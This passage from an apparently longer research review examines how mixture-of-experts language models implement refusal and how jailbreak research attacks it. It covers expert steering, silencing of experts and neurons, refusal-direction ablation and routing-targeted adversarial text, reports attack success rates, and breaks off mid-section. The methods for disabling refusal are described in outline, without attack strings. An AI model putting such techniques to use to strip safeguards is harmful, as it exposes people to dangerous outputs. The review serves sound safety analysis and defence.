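To make a model safer, Fayyaz and colleagues forced it to use the experts with the highest positive scores. For each token, they converted the router's logits into log-probabilities, s, and then raised the score of each expert e that they wanted to use just above the highest score in the layer:

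sₑ ← max(s) + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01

The layer then selects its top k experts as usual. In the four-expert example from the first section, the log-probabilities are −1.44, −3.44, −0.44 and −2.44, and the router picks experts 3 and 1 with weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Forcing expert 4 raises its score from −2.44 to −0.43. The layer now uses experts 4 and 3 with almost equal weights and no longer uses expert 1. A forced expert gets slightly more weight than the expert the router scored highest, but the layer still uses other experts.

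The safe setting forced 5 experts on in four of the six models, 15 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 20 in Mixtral. The changes apply to every token, including those for which a forced expert would normally be a poor choice. As more experts were changed in Qwen3, fluency dropped much sooner when they were forced on than when they were silenced.

In one example, a user asked Mixtral how to falsely accuse someone of a crime. The unaltered model listed the steps, while the steered model, as intended, declined and warned of the consequences for the person accused.

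### Results in both directions

Fayyaz and colleagues also steered the models away from safe answers by switching off or forcing on between 2% and 13% of each model's experts. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled safe. The columns for direct requests show averages across three sets of harmful requests, and those for jailbreaks show results for 60 harmful requests wrapped in a published role-play prompt.

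| Model | Direct, unaltered | Direct, steered safe | Direct, steered unsafe | Jailbreak, unaltered | Jailbreak, steered safe | Jailbreak, steered unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99 | 100 | 75 | 7 | 27 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74 | 81 | 39 | 12 | 17 | 8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 100 | 99 | 94 | 93 | 97 | 12 |
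| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100 | 100 | 93 | 97 | 97 | 47 |

Fayyaz and colleagues report in their abstract that steering improved safety by up to 20 percentage points. The largest gain was for Qwen3 under the jailbreak, where safe responses rose from 7% to 27%, so the steered model still gave unsafe answers to nearly three quarters of the requests. The next largest gain was 14 points, for Mixtral on one set of direct requests. Most of the other models already gave safe responses close to 100% of the time, so these tests left little room for improvement. Steering did not make the models refuse harmless requests. Every model in every setting complied with 100 harmless instructions that contained alarming verbs, such as how to "capture" precious moments.

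The largest fall from steering alone was 41 points, for Mixtral on one set of requests (from 66% to 25%). The average fall across all six models and the three sets of direct requests was about 15 points, and gpt-oss-20b barely changed.

Steering had its largest effect when combined with the jailbreak. On a separate set of 50 requests, gpt-oss-120b gave safe responses to 100% with the jailbreak alone, 90% with steering alone and 0% with both. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that a modest change in routing can be enough to make a model respond unsafely when a prompt is already testing its safeguards. On the same requests, the jailbreak alone had already reduced Qwen3's safe responses to 2%, and a second jailbreak reduced them to 48%. Adding steering changed neither figure.

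An appendix compares the chosen experts with simpler selections in gpt-oss-120b. With the simpler selections, 100% of responses stayed safe, compared with 0% for the paper's own selection. But the 0% comes from combining steering with the jailbreak, and the paper does not say whether the runs with simpler selections also included the jailbreak. If they did, this is strong evidence that the choice of experts matters. Otherwise, the fair comparison is with the 90% from steering alone, a difference of only five requests.

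The other controls are also incomplete. Another language model rated the fluency of each steered model, and all the scores were at least 96%. However, the judge rated only the grammar and style of replies to harmless prompts, so off-topic or useless replies to harmful prompts would not have lowered the scores.

In a separate experiment, Fayyaz and colleagues steered models to rely on documents supplied with a question, and also tested their general reading comprehension. Mixtral's score on one benchmark rose by 27 points, the best result in the experiment. But its score on another fell from 49% to 28%, and its reading comprehension fell from 95% to 88%. Steering can therefore improve the intended behaviour while damaging a related ability.

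### Deciding to refuse and wording a refusal

SteerMoE counts expert activations on the text of the answers, so, like *SAFEX*, it may find experts that word refusals rather than experts involved in deciding to refuse. All the safe answers came from 12 stock sentences, several of them apologies, while the harmful answers were ordinary prose on the subject of the question. In Qwen3, the single token "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most strongly linked to safety. Steering in the unsafe direction could therefore work by making it hard for the model to begin an apology, without changing how it decides which requests to refuse.

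Forcing these experts on did not make any of the models start refusing harmless instructions, which is some evidence against the idea that the experts only produce apologies. If that were all they did, forcing them on should have led to refusals whatever the request. But Fayyaz and colleagues forced on only a few experts, and many of the others still responded to the content of the request. The forced experts could therefore make a refusal more likely when other parts of the model have already detected harm, without detecting it themselves.

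### Larger effects in other attacks

Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *Large Language Lobotomy*, switched off experts in eight MoE models, including gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and raised the average attack success rate from 7.3% to 70.4%. Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, in *GateBreaker*, disabled individual neurons inside experts, at most 2.9% of those in the targeted expert layers, and raised the average attack success rate across eight models from 7.4% to 64.9%. Both attacks require control of the running model.

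Unlike *SAFEX*, *Large Language Lobotomy* includes a control that silences the same number of experts at random. The average attack success rate in this control was 16.9%. Random silencing raised the rate by 9.6 points, compared with 63.1 points for the targeted experts, so roughly 15% of the effect would have come from silencing that many experts at random. In Mixtral the share was about a third. The 15% figure may be too low because the random sets matched the targeted ones in number but not in how often the router uses them.

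These results are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that refusal depends on a small set of experts. On average, the attack silenced 19.5% of a model's experts to reach its highest success rate. The figure ranged from 8.7% in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE to 47.7% in Mixtral, where refusal again looks least concentrated. The 70.4% also depends on adjusting the intervention to each prompt. With one fixed intervention for all prompts, the best of three settings averaged 27.5%.

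The damage to the models varied. Phi-3.5-MoE became incoherent before the attack had much effect, and the attack's success rate reached only 29.4%. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a fixed intervention gave a success rate of 50%, but a heavier one gave 0% because the model no longer wrote coherent text. The average loss over five standard language tests was 3.5 points, but averages can hide large changes. For gpt-oss-20b, the average loss was only 0.5 points because a rise of 19.5 points on a test of simple inference cancelled most of the losses, including a fall from 82.0% to 64.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The unaltered model had scored only slightly above chance on the inference test, so the rise is weak evidence that its abilities survived.

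The researchers' success count dealt with only part of this problem. Llama Guard 3 labelled the replies, and then people removed those that consisted only of repeated random words or characters. A readable reply that was vague or answered a different question could still count as a success.

In *GateBreaker*, disabling a small share of neurons had nearly as large an effect as silencing whole experts, which suggests that silencing whole experts also removes much that has little to do with refusal. This fits the earlier finding that experts contain neurons serving several domains. Wu and colleagues also selected neurons in one model and disabled the same neurons in related models, which raised the average attack success rate from 17.9% to 67.7%. Related models are typically further-trained versions of the same base model, so this agrees with the evidence that later training changes a model's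 internal organisation only slightly.

The same approach can also configure a model's safety behaviour for different uses. *MASCing* (Te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by biasing the choice of experts, and reports consistent gains on three safety objectives across seven MoE models.

### Refusal outside the experts

Interventions can also show how much of refusal does not depend on the routed experts. Marbut and colleagues did this with steering vectors, which shift a model's activations along a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They first took the direction from a layer's full output, which combines the experts' output with contributions from attention and earlier layers. Steering with this direction gave attack success rates between 66% and 94% across gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE, each tested with and without a safety-related system prompt.

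They then took the direction from the output of a single expert. When they could choose the expert from many layers, this direction achieved 78% of the full layer's success rate on average. At the position in the network that worked best for the full layer, it achieved 54%. Both percentages include harmful answers that the unaltered models would have given anyway, and subtracting those answers lowers the averages to about 73% and 45%. OLMoE gave many such answers, responding to 64% of the harmful requests without any steering or system prompt. In Mixtral, the direction from a single expert at the full layer's best position had no effect.

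A single expert's output can therefore be enough to weaken refusal considerably, but part of the refusal signal bypasses the experts. That part seems to grow when the system prompt tells the model to be safe. At the full layer's best position, directions taken from expert outputs achieved 76% of the full layer's success rate without a system prompt, but only about half with one. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts store the refusal behaviour learned in training, while attention applies instructions from the system prompt. This is a hypothesis, because they did not isolate the attention layers.

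Another test compared experts whose use differed most between harmful and harmless prompts with experts chosen at random from the rest. The first group yielded better steering directions only in gpt-oss-20b, where its average success rate without a system prompt was 32%, compared with 12% for random experts. There was no clear difference in OLMoE. In Mixtral, random experts did better with both safety-related system prompts, by 21% to 4% in one case.

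This is a reason to be careful about selecting experts by counts, but it does not directly contradict SteerMoE. Marbut and colleagues counted only the top expert for each token at the end of the prompt, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues counted all the selected experts in the answer. Silencing an expert could also affect the model's behaviour even if that expert gives a poor steering direction.

### Measuring whether the answers are useful

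None of the attack results above required an answer to be of practical use to a wrongdoer. Zhang and colleagues repeated the SteerMoE and *SAFEX* interventions with stricter criteria on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and Phi-3.5-MoE. They judged each response in three stages:

1. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark had to label it harmful.
2. It had to pass automatic checks for well-formed text, which reject empty replies, endless repetition and strings of symbols.
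3. GPT-4o had to give it at least 4 out of 5 for staying on topic and being specific.

They also measured general ability with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Measure | SteerMoE | *SAFEX* |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 47.1% | 28.9% |
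| Harmful and well formed | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Harmful, well formed and useful | 12.9% | 6.6% |
| Loss on MMLU | 10.9 points | 24.5 points |
| Loss on TruthfulQA | 5.9 points | 18.7 points |

The *SAFEX* intervention greatly reduced performance on MMLU. DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 58.3% to 30.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. SteerMoE caused a smaller loss of 10.9 points, but this is still much larger than one would expect from the original fluency scores.

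To check the criteria, three of the researchers labelled 150 responses by hand. The full three-stage test matched their majority judgement 94.7% of the time. The first two stages alone matched it 76.7% of the time and wrongly counted 34 responses as successful attacks. The full test therefore seems much closer to what a person would call a harmful answer, although the labellers had also designed the test.

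Zhang and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since they propose a rival attack that reached 50.5% on the strictest measure. They tuned the number of experts in their own method to score well on that measure but ran the other methods with default settings. SteerMoE had no published setting for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, because Fayyaz and colleagues had left that model out. With better tuning, either earlier method might have produced more useful answers and done less damage.

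The first row for SteerMoE also does not match the original results. Fayyaz and colleagues found that, after steering, the four models tested in both papers gave unsafe answers to about 10% of direct requests on average. Zhang and colleagues report 45% for the same four models, and 12% on their strictest measure. The two papers used only partly overlapping sets of requests and different releases of Qwen3, but neither difference seems enough to explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues may have disturbed the models more strongly, or their classifier may have labelled broken text as harmful more readily than Llama Guard 3 did. Either way, the results of both papers suggest that steering alone led these four models to give a harmful and usable answer to roughly one direct request in ten.

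The re-measurement roughly separates lost refusals from damaged output. Of the SteerMoE responses that the classifier labelled harmful, 44% were not well-formed text, another 29% were off-topic or too vague to be useful, and 27% met all three criteria. For *SAFEX* the shares were 57%, 20% and 23%. So in about a quarter of the apparent successes, the model lost its refusal in a way that would matter in practice. Most of the rest were damaged or had no useful content.

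The quarter is probably a lower bound on how often the models stopped refusing. A model can stop refusing and still fail to write a good answer, so the same response can reflect both lost refusal and damage. The checks for well-formed text also reject unusually long responses, some of which may have been real answers. The division covers only *SAFEX* and SteerMoE without a jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues did not re-measure *Large Language Lobotomy* or *GateBreaker*, so it is unclear how many of the answers behind the 70.4% and 64.9% would have helped a wrongdoer.

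## Comparisons that hold the topic fixed

Suppose a model explains how burglar alarms work but refuses to explain how to bypass a neighbour's alarm. This could happen in two ways. The router might send the harmful request to experts that specialise in refusing. Or it might send both requests to the same home-security experts, which help produce an answer in one case and a refusal in the other because they receive different hidden states.

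To tell these apart, researchers have to change the intent or the response while keeping the topic the same, and measure how much the routing changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in three ways in *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, the paper that introduced RASET. They conclude that routing mainly follows the topic and that refusal may arise inside the experts that the router picks for that topic. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report the same measurements in *RARE*, with a few extra comparisons. The two teams overlap heavily, so this is not an independent replication.

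### Two measures of routing change

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the router's probabilities in two cases. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

The JSD is 0 when routing is identical and 1 when the two cases share no experts. Suppose a router splits its probability equally between experts A and B in one case. A 60–40 split between the same two experts in the other case gives a JSD of only 0.007, while an equal split between A and C gives 0.5. The researchers averaged the JSD over tokens and layers.

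To compute the top-8 overlap, the researchers added up each expert's routing weights over all the tokens they were examining and listed the eight experts with the highest totals in each layer. They made one list per layer for each side of the comparison, counted the experts that appeared on both, and averaged the count over the layers. A score of 8 means both sides had the same eight experts in every layer. Two random lists would share an average of 2 experts in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 per layer, and 0.5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128.

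### The same request, refused or answered

The first comparison used two continuations for each harmful prompt, a refusal and a compliant answer. The researchers fed these texts to the model instead of letting it write its own (teacher forcing) and recorded the routing on the continuation. As a baseline, they compared randomly paired refusals of different harmful prompts.

| Model | JSD, refusal and answer to one prompt | JSD, refusals of different prompts | Overlap, refusal and answer to one prompt | Overlap, refusals of different prompts |
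|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0135 | 0.3491 | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| gpt-oss | 0.0434 | 0.2466 | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.0054 | 0.0309 | 7.84 | 5.79 |

Changing the prompt altered the routing much more than changing the response did. The divergence was about 6 times as large in gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V2, and 26 times as large in Qwen3. A model therefore seems to use largely the same experts when refusing a request as when answering one on the same subject.

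However, this comparison cannot show how the model decides whether to refuse. A language model processes text from left to right, so the continuation does not affect the routing of the prompt before it. An expert that helps to recognise harm in the prompt would behave the same way in both cases, and the measurement leaves out the prompt anyway.

The result is also somewhat surprising, because one would expect two refusals to be routed fairly similarly. Refusals of different requests tend to share stock phrases, while a refusal and an answer use different words from the start. Earlier studies found that routing depends partly on the word being processed, and SteerMoE found that the word "Sorry" activated most of the experts it linked to safety in Qwen3. Perhaps the subject of the prompt affects routing during the continuation more than the continuation's own wording does, but the gap in Qwen3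 is large enough that a replication by another group would be useful.

### Harmless requests with an enforced refusal

The second comparison used harmless programming problems and requests to translate between Cherokee and English. To each request, the researchers added a fixed prefix designed to make the model refuse, then compared the routing with and without the prefix. They counted only the tokens of the original request. The last three rows of the table come from Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues.

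| Comparison | JSD | Top-8 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, with and without the prefix | 0.0098 | 7.04 |
| Translation, with and without the prefix | 0.0346 | 7.68 |
| Programming and translation, both with the prefix | 0.3379 | 2.93 |
| Programming and translation, neither with the prefix | 0.4149 | – |
| Programming and harmful requests | 0.5217 | – |
| Translation and harmful requests | 0.7072 | – |

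Switching between programming and Cherokee translation changed the routing 10 to 34 times as much as adding the prefix did. But these two tasks have unusually little in common, and comparing two translations on different subjects would have been a more demanding test.

A refusal requested in the prompt may also work differently from one learned in safety training. The requests were harmless, so the model only had to follow an instruction, not recognise harm. Marbut and colleagues found signs that a safety-related system prompt shifts more of the refusal signal outside the experts. If so, instructed refusals are the least likely to change the routing.

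In the last two rows, the harmful requests are routed very differently from both harmless tasks. But the two harmless tasks are also routed very differently from each other, so most of the gap between harmful and harmless requests could come from their subject matter alone.

### Harmful and harmless requests on one subject

The third comparison tests intent most directly. The researchers rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones while keeping the subject and sentence structure as similar as they could. For example, a request for plans to turn a city into ruins became one for plans to build a beautiful city.

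The average divergence within these matched pairs was 0.1006, compared with 0.2362 between random pairs of harmful requests and 0.2282 between random pairs of harmless ones. The divergence within matched pairs is more than 40% of that between unrelated requests, and three to ten times the effect of the refusal prefix, though Zhang, Li and colleagues describe it as modest.

Intent may not explain all of this difference, because the rewriting also changed some of the words. In some pairs it changed the subject too, as when a request about interfering in a marriage became one about courting someone. The published list has only seven pairs. A useful control would be pairs of harmless requests that differ by a similar number of words. If their divergence were also about 0.10, harmful intent would have no measurable effect on the average. If it were much lower, the routers would be responding to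 intent or to words closely tied to it. Even a small effect could be enough for a detector if it is consistent across requests.

### How an average can hide a few experts

The overlap figures might seem to rule out a small group of refusal experts, but they do not. A token in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes through 384 experts, 8 in each of 48 layers. *SAFEX* silenced 12 experts in this model and lowered its refusal rate by 22 points. Suppose that harmful intent replaced 12 of the 384 selections with refusal experts and left the other 372 alone. The average overlap would be

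8 × (1 − 12/384) = 7.75

This would look like almost identical routing, although it includes as many changes as the whole *SAFEX* intervention. Qwen3's measured overlap in the first comparison was even lower, at 7.18, so 0.82 experts per layer, or about 39 in the whole model, were on one list but not the other. The same calculation gives about two experts for gpt-oss-20b, and about four for DeepSeek-V2 if it is the 27-layer Lite version that the researchers used elsewhere.

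The divergence sets a tighter limit. If a layer gives each of its eight chosen experts an equal weight and replaces one with an unused expert, its JSD rises by 1/8. Twelve such replacements in different layers would give an average JSD of 12/48 × 1/8, or about 0.031. Qwen3's measured value was 0.0135, so replacements of this kind could have affected no more than about 43% of the tokens. The low divergence also suggests that many of the 39 differences were between experts with nearly equal weights, which one would not expect from a clear switch to a refusal route.

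But a refusal route might be needed only briefly. If the 12 replacements occurred in the first 5 tokens of a 100-token reply, they would add less than 0.002 to the average divergence. They would probably not affect the overlap, because the top-8 lists combine the weights from the whole continuation. The overlap can also miss changes in gpt-oss, which uses only four experts per token, because an expert that fell from third place to sixth would stop contributing but stay in the top eight.

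The three comparisons are therefore good evidence against a wholesale rerouting of harmful requests, but weak evidence against the existence of a few refusal experts, especially ones that act while the model reads the prompt or begins its reply. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues accept part of this, writing that their results "do not exclude behavior-associated experts".

Zhang, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a few experts until models complied with harmful requests, leaving the routers unchanged. They describe the routing as largely preserved. The overlap in routing before and after tuning was 7.03 for programming and 7.10 for translation, but only 5.66 for harmful requests, which is within the range they had found between refusals of different prompts (5.34 to 6.71). Routing for harmful requests therefore changed noticeably along with the models' behaviour, but this could be a side effect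 of the altered hidden states and not the reason the models complied.

### Changing refusal without changing the routes

A stronger argument for the topic-expert account is that researchers can make a model stop refusing while its routing stays almost the same. This is possible because the router's scores depend on only part of the hidden state. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router calculates 128 scores from a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, so the hidden state can change in at least 1,920 independent directions without affecting any score. The experts receive the whole hidden state, so they can respond to information that does not affect the routing.

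Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues tested this by restricting their changes to directions of that kind and correcting most of the routing changes in later layers. Across six models, the attack success rate averaged 8.9% without intervention, 14.6% when the same change could disturb the routing, and 53.3% when the routing was largely preserved. The success rate rose in every model. In Mixtral, the remaining differences in router logits were tiny in most reported layers. The intervention requires control of the running model.

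The score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 77.8% to 67.8% as a result. The success rates come from a classifier alone, without the checks for well-formed and useful text that had removed most of the apparent successes of SteerMoE and *SAFEX*, so the true rate of useful harmful answers is probably lower than 53.3%.

The experiment shows that a model can stop refusing without a change in routing, but it does not rule out dedicated refusal experts. If such experts exist, the router would have kept selecting them, but the altered hidden states they received might have prevented them from producing a refusal.

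### Refusal directions

Researchers can look for refusal in a model's hidden states as well as in its routing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction in the hidden states that controls refusal. Removing this direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

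The direction is the difference between two averages:

v = (average hidden state on harmful prompts) − (average hidden state on harmless prompts)

Both averages come from the same layer and token position. If each hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the refusal direction would be their difference, (2, 0). Subtracting it from a hidden state of (4, 2) gives (2, 2). This moves the state towards those of harmless prompts and leaves the second number unchanged.

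Later work suggests that this picture is too simple. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, such as declining dangerous requests or saying that a question is incomplete. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. Different directions can thus have similar effects, so a direction that changes refusal need not come from the part of the model that normally produces it.

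Recognising harm and deciding to refuse also appear to be separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that changing a model's harmfulness signal can make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while changing its refusal signal tends to make it refuse without changing how harmful it judges the instruction to be. According to the project page, the harmfulness signal is at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal signal is at a later position. Experts could be involved in one step but not the other.

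### Whole layers and single experts

Marbut and colleagues steered three MoE models with refusal directions of this kind. They derived the whole-layer version from a layer's full output.

For the single-expert version, they needed to know how each expert responds to harmful and harmless prompts, even if the router rarely selects it. They therefore forced every token through one expert at a time and calculated a direction from that expert's output alone. While the model answered, they subtracted this direction for every token, including tokens the router did not send to that expert, in proportion to the probability the router gave the expert. Another version combined the directions of all the experts the router chose in a layer.

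They tested each version at a location they chose (free) and at the layer and token position that had worked best for the whole-layer direction (fixed). The table shows the attack success rate as a percentage of the whole-layer rate, averaged over three system-prompt settings.

| Model | One expert, free | One expert, fixed | All chosen experts, free | All chosen experts, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
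| gpt-oss-20b | 75 | 46 | 69 | 70 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72 | 20 | 83 | 36 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 89 | 97 | 84 | 78 |
| Average | 78 | 54 | 78 | 61 |

The gap between 78% and 54% suggests that the best layer overall is often not the best place to find a single effective expert. The results behind the 54% average also vary widely between models, from 1% in Mixtral to 100% in OLMoE. Subtracting the harmful answers that the unaltered models already gave leaves OLMoE at about 93% and Mixtral at roughly zero.

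Success rates also don't show what the other replies contained. In the fixed version, the single-expert direction stopped nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's refusals but usually didn't produce a usable answer. The model refused only 3% of requests, compared with 9% for the whole-layer direction, but 59% of its replies were neither refusals nor real answers, and many of those were incoherent or contained stray reasoning.

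None of this shows that the chosen expert normally produces refusals. The hidden state that enters an expert already differs between harmful and harmless prompts, because attention and earlier layers have processed the text. An expert that handles an ordinary subject could pass on part of that difference, and subtracting that part might weaken refusal. The method finds places where researchers can change refusal, but refusal may begin elsewhere.

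### Whether routing points to the same experts

Marbut and colleagues found little evidence that routers send harmful requests to dedicated refusal experts. Such experts should be used more on harmful prompts and should also provide effective refusal directions. The researchers ranked the experts by how much their use differed between harmful and harmless prompts and compared this ranking with how strongly each expert's direction reduced the model's tendency to begin a refusal. The correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.32 across the nine combinations of model and system prompt.

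They also looked for the expert whose direction was most similar to the whole layer's. Ranked by difference in use, this expert came 1st and 17th in two of the Mixtral runs, but between 56th and 288th in the other seven. The two measures may be at least weakly related, since all six ranks for gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE fall in the top half of those models' experts. But these experts still rank far too low to appear on a short list of safety-critical experts based on counts.

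gpt-oss-20b was the only model in which experts selected by their use gave better directions than random ones. Marbut and colleagues suggest that differences in routing may identify experts that detect harm, while refusal directions identify experts that produce the refusal. This would explain the mismatch and fits the evidence that detecting harm and refusing are separate steps, but they did not test this explanation.

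### The remaining explanations and how to separate them

Some models could still have dedicated refusal experts. Silencing selected experts lowers refusal more than silencing random ones, and Jiang, Huang and colleagues report in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* that certain routing configurations can turn safe outputs into harmful ones. These results show that forcing a change of route can affect refusal, but not that harmful requests normally take a special route.

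Refusal could instead arise inside the experts that handle the topic. This fits the high overlap in routing between refusals and answers, and the experiments that changed refusal with little change in routing. It would also explain why silencing experts so often damages the answers, since the model would need the same experts to write about the topic.

The most plausible explanation may be that refusal depends on a mix of mechanisms that varies by model, with attention and other shared parts also contributing. Single experts gave strong refusal directions in OLMoE but had no effect at the same position in Mixtral, and routing helped to find useful experts only in gpt-oss-20b. No result so far implies that all MoE models organise refusal in the same way.

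An experiment on a different task shows how researchers could test this. Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, asked nine MoE models to judge whether a step in a worked solution was correct. They then replaced a model's router logits with logits recorded on another solution, the donor, while leaving the text unchanged. Replacing the logits in all layers shifted the judgement in every model. But the donor's correctness mattered in only one model, again gpt-oss-20b, where a donor with an error pushed the judgement towards "incorrect" more than a correct donor did. Yet linear probes on the router logits could tell correct steps from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 in the eight models tested. The donor's correctness mattered in five of the nine models when the researchers instead replaced expert outputs in a single layer, and in eight when they replaced the full hidden state after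 the layer.

The same design would work for refusal. Researchers could run one request twice, once with routing recorded on a harmful donor prompt and once with routing from a harmless one. The donors would share a subject and nearly all their wording, so both should disturb the topic routing about equally. A consistent difference in refusals would then have to come from the part of the routing that reflects intent. The researchers would repeat the test with the donors' expert outputs, and again with their attention outputs.

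If harmful requests depend on dedicated routes, the harmful donor's routing alone should produce more refusals than the harmless donor's. If topic experts do the refusing, swapping the routing should have little effect on refusals, while swapping the expert outputs should have a large effect. The attention test is needed because experts might only pass on a refusal signal from attention. The researchers would also have to read the replies to tell lost refusals from garbled text.

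## Attacks through prompts, fine-tuning and hidden triggers

Most of the attacks in the earlier sections require control of the running model. Attackers without that control can still send prompts, supply training data to a fine-tuning service, or publish an altered copy of a model.

### Attacks that use only text

Two studies from 2026 look for text that changes which experts a model uses. In both, the researchers prepare the text on an open-weight model whose routing they can inspect, then add it to harmful requests.

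*RouteHijack* (Xu, Belguith and colleagues, 2026) tests one prepared piece of text per model on 313 harmful requests and compares it with GCG, a well-known attack that also uses a model's internals to search for text but ignores routing. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Model | No attack | GCG | RouteHijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 3.2 | 6.2 | 34.7 |
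| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.6 | 32.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4.2 | 21.1 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 19.8 | 78.6 | 89.1 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 2.6 | 8.0 | 72.2 |
| Pangu Pro MoE | 5.2 | 7.4 | 55.9 |
| Average | 7.1 | 21.9 | 69.3 |

Adding the same text to ordinary test questions lowered the models' average score by only 1.3 points, so the text did not work by making the models generally incoherent.

*MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller advantage. When the researchers prepared and tested the text on the same open model, their attack succeeded on an average of 37.8% of requests across six models, compared with 28.9% for GCG. Both studies took their requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, yet GCG's success rate on Phi-3.5-MoE was 6.2% in one and 46.7% in the other. The apparent benefit of targeting the routing therefore depends heavily on how the researchers set up GCG.

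### Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

An attack on a hosted service has to work on a model other than the one used to prepare it. Xu and colleagues tried their text on five related versions of the models they had used, such as copies fine-tuned for reasoning or code. The average success rate rose from 27.7% without the text to 61.2% with it. They did not test whether GCG's text would transfer equally well.

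Fei and colleagues compared their own attack with GCG on fine-tuned versions of their six models. GCG succeeded on 29% of requests, only slightly below its 31% on the original models, and their own attack succeeded on 38%. Text prepared on one model seems to work on closely related models whether or not it targets routing.

In a harder test, Fei and colleagues sent 110 harmful requests to each of six commercial services, including GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. They also combined their attack with FFA, a published jailbreak that does not take routing into account.

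| Attack | Average success rate on six services |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| GCG | 0.3% |
| Misrouter | 3.8% |
| FFA | 35.1% |
| Misrouter and FFA together | 39.7% |

The paper presents the combined result as an improvement from 20.8% to 39.7%, but 20.8% is the average of four rival attacks, including GCG, which almost never succeeded. Adding Misrouter to FFA raised the success rate by less than 5 percentage points. Part of that gain came from Microsoft's Phi-4, where success on one set of requests rose from 0% to 10%. Phi-4 is a dense model, so a change in expert routing cannot explain the rise.

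Text-only attacks on commercial services clearly can work, but there is little evidence so far that targeting the routing makes them much stronger.

### Whether the routing change causes the success

A successful jailbreak changes the model's reply, and the model uses different experts for different replies. Altered routing after a successful attack is therefore weak evidence that the change in routing caused the attack to succeed.

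Xu and colleagues measured routing at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. The probability the routers gave to experts linked to refusal fell by 29% on average, but the size of the fall had almost no correlation with the attack's success rate across the seven models (rank correlation about −0.07). In Hunyuan the probability rose by almost 5%, and the attack still succeeded on 72% of requests. Xu and colleagues suggest that providers could watch for the shift and block such prompts before the model answers, but this might miss an attack like the one on Hunyuan.

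Routing during the reply shifted in the expected direction in all seven models. This was close to inevitable, because Xu and colleagues had labelled the experts by comparing refusals with harmful answers, so any jailbreak that replaced refusals with harmful answers would tend to produce the same shift.

Their attack also discourages refusal wording directly. Without that part, which they did not test alone, the success rate fell from 69.3% to 29.1%. It fell to 30.5% when the attack targeted experts picked by their use on prompts instead of replies, which is some evidence that the choice of experts matters. But experts picked from replies include those that help write refusals, so suppressing them may also discourage refusal wording. The attack targeted a fifth of the experts linked to refusal or harm at each end of the ranking. Targeting only a tenth gave a success rate of 17.0%, which does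 not fit well with the claim that safety depends on a small subset of experts.

Fei and colleagues separated the effects more clearly in Qwen1.5-MoE. They prepared text to change the routing, make a harmful answer more likely, or do both. A lower routing score means the routing is closer to what the attacker wants.

| Aim of the text | Attack success rate | Routing score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 5.0% | 3.93 |
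| Change the routing | 21.7% | 3.60 |
| Make a harmful answer likely | 63.3% | 3.91 |
| Both | 80.0% | 3.86 |

Of the three texts, the one that changed the routing most was the least successful. Adding the routing aim to the other aim raised success by about 17 percentage points, or 10 of the 60 requests. Changed routing may therefore contribute to an attack, but most of the success in this model had other causes.

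A defence test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers gave extra safety training to the experts they considered weakly protected, the combined attack's success rate fell from 80.0% to 26.7%. The routing score also fell, to 3.70, so the text was apparently still steering requests towards the intended experts, but those experts now helped less. Fei and colleagues call the protection limited, although it cut successful attacks by two thirds.

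Neither team tested the attack text with the routing held fixed. If the attack still worked in that test, the change in routing would be a side effect.

### How fine-tuning moves harmful requests to other experts

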